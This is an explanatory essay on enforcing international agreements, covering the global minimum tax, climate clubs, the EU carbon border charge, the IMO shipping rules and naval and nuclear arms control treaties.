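President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* explains that his administration particularly disliked the third rule, because it could let other countries tax the profits American companies made in the United States. In May, Congress considered an extra tax, known as section 899, on companies and investors from countries that had adopted the rule.

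On 28 June 2025, the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, gave way and agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third rules. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. In January 2026, the 147 members of the wider OECD-led group that had negotiated the tax accepted the exemption. Barrett's requirement that punishers should not prefer to renegotiate was not met, because the other governments could have taxed American companies but preferred a weaker agreement to a tax war with the United States.

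American groups still owe the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate. In the example, if the low-tax country collects the 8 itself, the American and German groups both pay 13. If that country doesn't collect it, the German group still pays 13, but the American group pays 5 plus whatever it owes under a separate American minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax lets companies average their tax rates across countries, so a company with 100 of profit taxed at 5% in one country and 100 taxed at 25% in another has an average rate of 15% and would probably owe nothing more.

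A low-tax country might therefore want to charge its domestic top-up to all groups except American ones. Guidance from September 2026, described in Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework For Legislative* (2026), makes this harder. If a country taxes only groups that would otherwise owe a top-up elsewhere, the tax generally does not count towards the 15%. A German group could then have to pay both countries, and would have good reason to leave.

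Other countries may want the same treatment as the United States, and Koch and colleagues cite a report that Brazil has asked for it. Sarson, in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, thinks the new rules make it hard for countries without a comparable minimum tax to get that treatment. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that groups based elsewhere will move their parent companies to the United States, but it is too early to know how many will.

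### Who applies the rules

By mid-2026, 63 of the 218 jurisdictions for which Koch and colleagues had information applied at least one of the three rules. Of these, 62 applied a domestic top-up tax, 47 the parent-company rule and 33 the third rule. China, India and the United States had adopted none.

More than half of the 62 were in Europe, where an EU directive obliges member states to adopt the rules. The EU can take a member to court if it ignores a directive, although five small members had used an option to delay. Countries outside Europe had only the incentives described above, and far fewer of them joined.

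Many tax havens did join, however. Of the 22 that Koch and colleagues identified, 14 had a domestic top-up tax. They count Bermuda among the havens without one, but it had introduced a 15% corporate income tax that works in much the same way and applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands had neither tax.

The long fall in ordinary corporate tax rates also stopped. The OECD average rose to 24.2% in 2025, and the average in tax havens rose from 13.3% to 14.6% between 2021 and 2025. The minimum tax may be one reason, but governments also needed money after the pandemic. Ireland kept its 12.5% rate and Hungary its 9% rate, and both charge large groups the top-up tax separately.

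### Revenue below the forecasts

The first forecasts were much too high, at least for the early years. In the table, the two earliest forecasts come from International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*, and the dollar figures for the next one come from Regfollower. The estimate for 2024 comes from a Reuters report on the website of the radio station WDEZ, and the latest forecast comes from OECD (2026).

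| OECD estimate | Extra revenue per year | Share of global corporate tax |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2020 | $150 billion | – |
| Forecast in January 2023 | $220 billion | 9% |
| Forecast in 2024 | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| Estimate for 2024, made in 2026 | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% |
| Forecast in 2026, with the US exemption | – | 3.2–5.4% |

Few countries applied the tax in 2024, and none yet applied the third rule, which partly explains the low figure for that year. The estimate is also uncertain because the OECD study behind it, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, compares companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. The largest multinationals are hundreds of times bigger and may have responded differently.

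The study found no significant fall in investment or jobs in the first year. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lower taxes, considers this finding premature because companies take years to change their investment plans. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), he calculates that the tax will eventually reduce investment by about 8%.

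Michel also argues that countries never needed a global agreement, because each could have taxed the foreign profits of its own companies, as the United States has since 2017. This objection is reasonable, and the largest tax increases in the OECD study were at companies whose home countries applied the parent-company rule. But when a country does this alone, its companies are at a disadvantage against foreign rivals and have a reason to move their headquarters. The United States could take that risk more easily than most countries because its home market is huge.

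Tax havens have done well so far. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the global minimum tax. Guernsey's treasury lead told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of it. Companies may still be waiting to see how the rules work.

### Competing with tax credits

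A government that can't offer a low rate can give money back in other ways, and the rules treat some of these more favorably than others. Suppose a company with no payroll or assets to exclude has a profit of 100 and pays 15 in tax, and the government gives it a research credit of 5. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the company has paid only 10% and owes a top-up of 5, so it gains nothing from the credit.

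But the rules count certain credits as income, including those the government will pay out in cash. The company has then paid 15 on a profit of 105, or 14.3%, so it owes a top-up of only 0.75 and keeps 4.25 of the credit.

Governments are responding to the minimum tax by competing through tax credits and other incentives. Bermuda announced tax credits along with its new 15% tax, and the January 2026 package made the treatment of incentives linked to real activity more favourable. In the EU, this kind of competition began before the minimum tax. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) estimates that rate cuts lowered the average effective tax rate by 0.9 percentage points, and that new deductions and similar changes lowered it by another 0.6. The EU Tax Observatory expects the minimum tax to speed up the shift towards such measures (*The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition*, 2025).

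Countries can still compete freely through these credits, though this may be better than competing on tax rates. A haven could attract profits with a low rate even if the company had only a nominal office there, but a research credit requires the company to employ some researchers. The credit still costs the government revenue, and voters may find it harder to see how much.

### Do standards race to the bottom too?

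The argument about taxes should also apply to pollution limits and labour laws, since they too raise companies' costs. But the political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can also raise standards. American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they built cars that met its limits. Other states later adopted the same limits, and Congress raised the national ones. A company that has paid to meet a strict standard may even want the same standard elsewhere, so that its rivals have to pay too.

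Studies of labour standards have found movement both up and down. In *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009), Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash studied 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws, but the link with how employers treated workers was weaker. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati looked at 135 countries over nearly the same years in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013). They found that a country's standards tended to fall when other countries' standards fell. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in law, and strongest where standards were already weak.

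The two studies can be reconciled. A government under pressure from both foreign customers and investors can pass a strict labour law and then enforce it loosely, because customers can read the law but rarely see whether inspectors visit factories.

The evidence for a race to the bottom is weaker for pollution. David Konisky found in 2007 that American states adjusted their enforcement of environmental law to match that of the states they competed with, but they tightened it as well as loosened it. One likely reason is that controlling pollution has usually cost American manufacturers less than 1% of their sales. Few companies would move a factory to save so little, although the cost is much higher for the dirtiest industries.

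Vogel's mechanism also works best for rules about the product itself. Officials can test a car's exhaust at the border, but they cannot tell from the car whether the people who built it worked 40 hours a week or 60. A large market can therefore get other countries to tighten their exhaust limits far more easily than their limits on working hours. To influence working hours, it would have to inspect foreign factories or turn away goods from countries it does not trust. The EU plans something similar with a ban on products made using forced labour, due to apply from December 2027.

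## Climate clubs and sanctions on countries that stay out

Countries with large markets can also tax imports from a country whose government refuses to adopt a policy at home. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed using the threat of such taxes against countries that free ride on others' efforts to limit climate change. Members of his club would set a minimum price on carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

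Without a threat like this, each country cuts its emissions only as far as it benefits from the cuts. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50. Nordhaus calculates that if each country's damage is proportional to the size of its economy, the average world price is about 12% of the efficient price. Voluntary coalitions raise the average only slightly because, as Barrett found, they tend to stay small.

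The tariff restricts trade, which countries want for reasons unrelated to the climate, so the pressure it puts on them does not depend on what the limit protects. In principle, a club could use the same tariff to protect a costly value that brings no one a profit, such as a short working week. Nordhaus advises against using it for every good cause, because it puts at risk the open trade that governments spent decades negotiating.

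### What the United States would choose

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and assumed that each joins the club if doing so raises its income, after subtracting climate damage. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, each with eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%.

In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other high-income countries have joined the club, and the United States has to decide whether to do the same. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

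| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out of the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one.

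Most of that gain is temporary, however. The $36.7 billion comes from taxing imports from countries still outside the club, and it disappears once they join. Nordhaus estimates that if every other region were a member and the tariff were 2%, leaving would cost the United States $10 billion in trade. Leaving would also save it $8.2 billion, so it would gain less than $2 billion by staying.

### Why a high carbon price drives members away

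In Nordhaus's model, no region joins the climate club without a tariff on countries that stay out. The coalition collapsed every time he started the model with the rich countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no trade penalties.

| Carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or nearly all join at 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | All or nearly all join at 2–3% |
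| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

The $100 club fails because cutting emissions gets more expensive as the cuts get deeper, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. In the simplest version of the model, raising the carbon price from $25 to $100 quadruples the cut in emissions and multiplies its cost by sixteen. If climate damage per tonne also quadruples, the United States would save roughly $130 billion a year by staying out, compared with $8.2 billion at the $25 price. A 10% tariff might cost it $50 billion, if the loss grew in proportion to the tariff.

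The penalty also weakens as countries leave, because fewer members charge it. At medium tariffs, a club that aims for a carbon price of $100 therefore ends up with a lower average world price than one that aims for $50.

Members could threaten a much higher tariff, but they might not want to carry out the threat. A small tariff can benefit a large importer because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business. Once the tariff rises beyond a certain point, the importer loses more from reduced trade than it gains from lower prices. Members then have the same problem as the punishers in Barrett's repeated games, who would rather forgive an offender than harm themselves by punishing it.

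### Border taxes and clubs compared

Many governments have considered a milder measure, a border tax based on the emissions from making each imported product. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares the two approaches in a model with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. The model uses trade and emissions data for 2014 and values the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $156.

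If every government charged the carbon tax that suited it best, global emissions would fall by 5.4%. Adding the best border taxes would increase the cut to 6.6%, but a globally efficient carbon tax would cut emissions by 41%. Border taxes would therefore close only 3.4% of the gap between acting alone and full cooperation.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give three reasons. Border taxes in the model depend on the average emissions of a country's whole industry, so a factory gains nothing by becoming cleaner. The taxes also don't apply to goods that never cross a border, and industries that trade little cause over 80% of emissions from production. Finally, the taxes reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes fuel cheaper for countries that do not tax it.

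A club avoids much of this by pushing governments to tax emissions at home. The table shows the highest carbon price at which every country in the model would join, depending on who founds the club.

| Founders | Carbon price | Cut in global emissions | Share of the efficient cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

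When the EU and the United States found the club, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Their membership increases the penalty for the countries still outside. China joins in the fifth round, and Australia and India join last, leaving no country outside to pay a tariff.

These results are more optimistic than Nordhaus's partly because the penalties are higher. Each member imposes the trade taxes that would benefit it most, typically equivalent to a tariff of about 17%. The threat to impose these taxes is also easier to believe than a threat that would make members poorer if they carried it out.

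### The assumptions behind a successful club

The Climate Club that Germany launched through the G7 in 2022 is a forum for discussion, without a common carbon price or penalties for outsiders. Researchers can use simulations to estimate how many countries a given tariff might bring into a club that had both, and at what carbon price countries would start to leave. But nobody can check these estimates against experience, because no such club has existed.

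Farrokhi and Lashkaripour checked how emissions in their model respond to carbon taxes, using changes in taxes and emissions between 2014 and 2022, and found no clear sign of error. They also varied the cost of climate damage and several other assumptions, which didn't change the broad comparison. Nordhaus found that different estimates of how much importers gain from tariffs hardly affected club membership, but the cost of cutting emissions affected it considerably, especially at carbon prices of $50 and $100.

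The political assumptions are harder to defend. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he would change trade law to forbid it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let outsiders impose the trade taxes on members that are most profitable for themselves. They do not let outsiders threaten to hurt a country when doing so would also hurt the outsiders. In both models, governments pursue national income and do not reject a profitable agreement out of ideology or to please a domestic industry.

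Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that the founders stay. They check that each founder is better off than before the club existed, but it might do better still by leaving. From US environmental taxes, they estimate that the United States values the damage it suffers from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $7, but as a founder alongside the EU it would have to charge $53. Finus's objection to models in which some countries can commit to moving first applies here too.

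Newer research looks more closely at who would join and on what terms. Bourany (2025) models a planner who chooses the club's members, carbon tax and tariffs together, when countries differ in both climate damage and the cost of carbon taxes. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* (Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, 2026) examines how governments could add carbon pricing to their existing trade agreements.

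### The Montreal Protocol

The closest thing to a successful climate club is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They also considered banning imports that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics, and decided this would be impractical. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

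It also helped that DuPont and other chemical companies could make substitutes at moderate cost, and that the United States had much to gain. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, the United States loses $1.2 billion a year by joining a climate agreement without tariffs.

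Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply. Since 1990, a fund has also given them more than $4 billion to cover the additional cost of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had large domestic markets and made their own CFCs, joined only after rich countries had agreed to create the fund. South Korea, which depended more on exports, is a common example of a country that joined to protect its trade.

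The sanctions' effect is hard to isolate because the money and the trade restrictions arrived within a few years of each other. Members rarely had to punish outsiders, perhaps because the threat worked so well that nobody tested it, or perhaps because countries joined mainly for other reasons. The sanctions probably mattered most for exporters that would otherwise have gained by making CFCs after everyone else stopped. They are unlikely to explain why the United States wanted a treaty.

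Some companies in member countries still cheated. In 2018, the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012 than before. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where some foam manufacturers had used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. After the discovery, China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

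The threat of trade restrictions did not prevent this cheating, contrary to what Barrett's argument would suggest, probably because a trade ban on China would have only indirectly threatened the companies that cheated. Detecting them took about six years, even though CFC-11 has no natural source and, unlike secretly long working hours, leaves a trace in the atmosphere that is easy to measure.

### Europe's carbon border charge

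The EU's border charge is less demanding than a climate club. Since January 2026, importers have owed it on cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. They cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, so it is too early to measure much of the charge's effect.

The EU is phasing in the charge as it phases out the free emission permits it gives its own producers. Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the EU's benchmark for that steel is 1.4 tonnes, and a permit for one tonne of emissions costs €75. In 2026, EU producers still get free permits for 97.5% of the benchmark, or 1.365 tonnes, so the importer owes the charge on the remaining 0.635 tonnes, which comes to about €48 per tonne of steel. In 2034, when the free permits end, the importer will owe the charge on all 2 tonnes, or €150.

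If the mill has already paid a carbon price of €20 per tonne at home, the importer can deduct it, which reduces the 2034 charge to €110. The mill's government therefore has a reason to collect the money before the EU does, much as low-tax countries do under the global minimum tax. The charge also reflects a factory's actual emissions if the importer can document them. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour note that this may avoid the first weakness of the border taxes in their model.

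Unlike a club's tariff, the charge covers only certain goods. If a country sold the EU €50 billion of goods a year, including €2 billion of steel and other covered products, a charge averaging 10% of the covered products' value would come to €200 million. A 4% tariff on everything would come to €2 billion. The country could also reduce the charge by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, without cutting its total emissions. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed measures against evasion and an extension of the charge to about 180 further products, such as machinery containing steel.

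The EU's border charge gave Turkey, China and India another reason to adopt or expand carbon pricing. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to create an emissions trading system, and India has been preparing one. China extended its existing system to steel, cement and aluminium, though its government had long planned to do so. Britain plans to introduce a similar border charge in 2027.

Other countries have resisted the charge. Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. In a trade deal that August, the United States got the EU to promise more flexibility in applying the charge. India objected strongly during trade talks with the EU. Those talks ended in January 2026 with the charge still in place, but the EU promised India any concession it gives to others. If the EU keeps making exceptions for large trading partners, smaller ones will face the strictest version.

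### The objection from poorer exporters

Many poorer countries object that the charge makes them pay for a problem that rich countries mostly caused. Much of their industry runs on coal, and buying cleaner equipment means borrowing at high interest rates. Small exporters may also struggle to document their emissions. Most of the revenue will go to the EU's budget, but workers in countries much poorer than any in the EU will bear some of the burden.

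A full club would also spread the burden unevenly. Nordhaus assumes that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and asks which common carbon price each region would prefer. The EU would choose $38, China $14 and South Africa $9. South Africa joins in only 45% of the cases with a tariff and is one of the few regions that often lose, because its economy emits a lot for its size.

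Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they reach middle income. This would leave out very little of the world's emissions, but it would not help India or South Africa. In 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed minimum carbon prices of $75 a tonne for rich countries, $50 for emerging economies such as China and $25 for poorer ones such as India. A lower price would make joining cheaper, though some factories might move to the countries that charge it.

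Rich countries could also return the revenue or pay for cleaner factories. *Climate clubs and carbon border adjustments* describes such redistribution as necessary to keep countries in the agreement, not as charity. Nordhaus worries that bargaining over money would break up the club. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and agree to take 100 each. If a majority can change the terms, two of them could take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which would then have reason to make a new offer. The ozone fund limited this problem by paying the documented costs of switching instead of dividing the total gain.

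*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes letting each country use any regulations that achieve the club's goal, partly because a WTO ruling on shrimp imports requires importing countries to accept effective alternatives. This would help a country that can close coal plants more easily than it can pass a carbon tax. But members would have to agree on how much a ban or a subsidy is worth, and each government would have an incentive to exaggerate the value of its own.

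### Threats against a shipping rule

The same kinds of penalty can stop countries from joining a limit. In April 2025, governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a plan to charge ships for emissions above certain thresholds. The money would reward cleaner ships and help countries vulnerable to climate change, according to the Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the rules would cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of the industry's emissions.

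The first charges would have covered only about a tenth of the price difference between fuel oil and sustainable methanol. Burning enough ordinary fuel to release a gigajoule of energy causes about 93 kilograms of emissions. In 2028, a ship would have paid $380 a tonne on 4% of those emissions and $100 a tonne on a further 13%, or about $2.60 in all. In October 2026, a gigajoule of fuel oil cost $22.78 in Singapore and a gigajoule of sustainable methanol cost $48.47, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). The charges were due to rise, however, and cleaner ships would also have received rewards.

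The US government had good reason to stop the whole agreement, because the United States could not avoid the rules just by rejecting them. Under the IMO's pollution convention, countries that apply a rule also enforce it on visiting ships from countries that do not. American exporters would have paid higher freight rates too, since most of their goods travel on foreign ships.

The United States left the April 2025 talks on the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework for shipping and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. That month, 63 governments voted for the plan and 16 against. Before the vote on formal adoption in October, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with restrictions on their ships in American ports, extra port fees, visa limits for crews and sanctions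 on officials, according to Container News' *U.S. Government rejects proposed IMO global carbon tax on shipping*. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

The threats probably changed some votes, but Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed the plan for their own reasons, and a government could support a delay without rejecting the rules. The United States did not have to carry out the penalties it had threatened before the vote. The plan's supporters had no comparable penalty for countries that blocked it.

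The plan survived another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, as Schuler reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But delegations negotiated for five days in late November without agreeing on a text. Some argued that the pollution convention did not allow mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

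In December, the IMO's environment committee approved a compromise that weakens the earlier measures (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). Governments again put off deciding whether to adopt the rules (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). The new proposal reopens the targets for cleaner fuel and the system of charges (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026), and the rules are now unlikely to take effect before 2029. Any substantial change has to circulate among governments for six months before they can adopt it.

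The EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024, so some limits remain without a global agreement. Shipping companies would prefer one set of rules, and 107 industry organisations urged governments to agree on them before the December meeting, but this has not been enough to offset American pressure. The United States needed only to delay a vote, which is easier than keeping a threat believable for decades, as a club must do to hold a limit in place.

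## Arms limits, and proposals to slow AI development

States that agree to limit their weapons rarely enforce the agreement with tariffs. If one side breaks it, the other can start building again, as players in a repeated game stop cooperating with someone who cheats. Building weapons is expensive for both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016. If two rivals each halved their forces, neither would gain much advantage over the other, and both could spend the savings on things they valued more. Yet few rivals have made such agreements.

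### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger battleships. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that Japan would have run out of money first, forcing it to give up its place as a leading naval power or go to war. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates accepted limits because an arms race would burden the economy, and some Americans wanted to spend the money at home.

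Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, partly "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). They limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and capped each new one at 35,000 tons. The reference article *Washington Naval Treaty* includes ships that were only planned in its count of those scrapped.

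| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 30 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 23 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 17 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |

American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the year to June 1921 to about $330 million two years later. Some of that fall would have happened without the treaty, because the war was over and Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships. The treaty's effect on battleships is clearer. Britain started two in late 1922, as the treaty allowed, and after that none of the three largest navies started another until 1937. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, had extended their ban on starting new battleships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reprints the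 text).

The navies went on competing in smaller ships. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the others would accept, so the Washington treaty did not limit their number. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, which soon became the standard design (Naval Gazing, 2018). The London treaty then limited cruisers with guns that large, so Japan built cruisers with fifteen slightly smaller guns, and the United States built its own version.

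Some navies also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, which the U.S. Navy describes as a perhaps unintended result of the treaty. Two of Japan's converted carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. But for most of the time the treaty was in force, competing in cruisers cost less than competing in battleships had, since a cruiser had less than a third of the tonnage of a full-sized battleship.

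Japanese officers resented having a smaller naval quota than the Americans and the British. On 29 December 1934, three years after occupying Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty (EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*), which ended two years later. In 1937 Japan started building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. But the moderates had been right that Japan could not keep up in an arms race. In 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%.

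The treaty did not prevent a war, but it reduced the burden of competition for 14 years and lasted much longer than most of the cartels described earlier. Some critics blame it for weakening Britain, whose shipyards lost skilled workers and the capacity to make armour, which slowed later rearmament. A limit that saves money this way can also leave its members less able to respond when one of them defects.

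### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

The battleship limits did not rely on inspections, because battleships took years to build in open dockyards where spies and newspapers could count them. Rivals who want to limit something easier to hide have to let each other's inspectors in, and Coe and Vaynman argue that negotiations often fail over this. Inspectors who can look anywhere will notice cheating, but they will also see where the defences are weak. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather attack.

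Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2 points a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. Success would be worth 100 points more to the state than being caught. Keeping the agreement is worth 20 points more than losing it, and the state loses those 20 if inspectors catch it or if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon will then be obvious. If inspectors catch an unfinished programme with probability *p*, the state will not cheat when

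20 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*) ≥ 0.1 × 100 − 2,

which means that *p* has to be at least one third. These are invented figures put into a simplified form of Coe and Vaynman's condition, leaving out the discount for one year's delay.

Suppose that inspections thorough enough to catch more than 60% of programmes would show the other side how to win a war with small losses. An agreement can still work with a detection rate between 33% and 60%. But if the programme had a 20% chance of success each year, inspectors would have to catch 88% of attempts, which is above the 60% limit, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two sides could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat. They show in an online appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

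Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which the United States took as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. The sites Iraq protected most were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him, which was also in charge of concealing the weapons programmes. Saddam had reason to fear that inspections would endanger him, because the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness to inspection and the regime's safety. That may go too far, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

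Britain had a similar problem between the world wars. France would agree to limit armies and air forces only if there were inspections, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and conscripts could quickly return to the ranks. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft.

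During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count from space. Talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after spy satellites had improved. Missiles on trucks were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, American inspectors used a sensor that detected whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

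Arguments over inspection delayed the treaty even after the two sides had settled which missiles to ban, which is good evidence for the theory. But there were other obstacles. In the first round of talks, the Soviet Union had rejected the American proposal to ban all such missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power between the two rounds, wanted better relations generally. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they studied made up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how large the races were, but not how much of that spending easier inspection would have saved.

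### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members never agreed on inspections. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. The earlier calculations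 suggest that punishment this late will deter hardly anyone.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Because it had nuclear weapons, it had little use for biological ones, and it did not want to show poorer countries how to build a cheap substitute. It therefore kept to the limit without any assurance that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Most other members also seem to have complied, but most had probably never wanted such weapons.

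Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefences and drug companies' secrets. The Admiralty had made a similar objection 70 years earlier.

Detecting cheating may not be enough either. An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations because it wants to protect the agreement. This is Barrett's problem of the punisher who would rather forgive. The history of the 1987 missile treaty gives the argument some support. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and Russia later tested a missile that the United States considered illegal. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 but stayed in the treaty until 2019. By then it also wanted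 to respond to China, which had never joined and had built many missiles in the range the treaty banned.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that it had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside them, so each side became less able to check the other's claim every year.

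Russia offered to keep observing the limits for a time, but the United States refused because it wanted a treaty that included China. Fox News cites estimates that the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads and that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. China says it will not negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller. In 1922 Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage because it expected to lose an open race. China, by contrast, can afford to keep building, and a freeze at the projected numbers would leave it with a quarter of the American total.

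The main obstacle to accepting Russia's offer was a third rival outside the agreement, as it was for the mackerel fleets. The conflict between openness and security does not explain the refusal, because the offer would have needed no new inspections. Weisiger (2024) argues more generally in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that adversaries have to want to negotiate before it is useful to ask how to verify the result.

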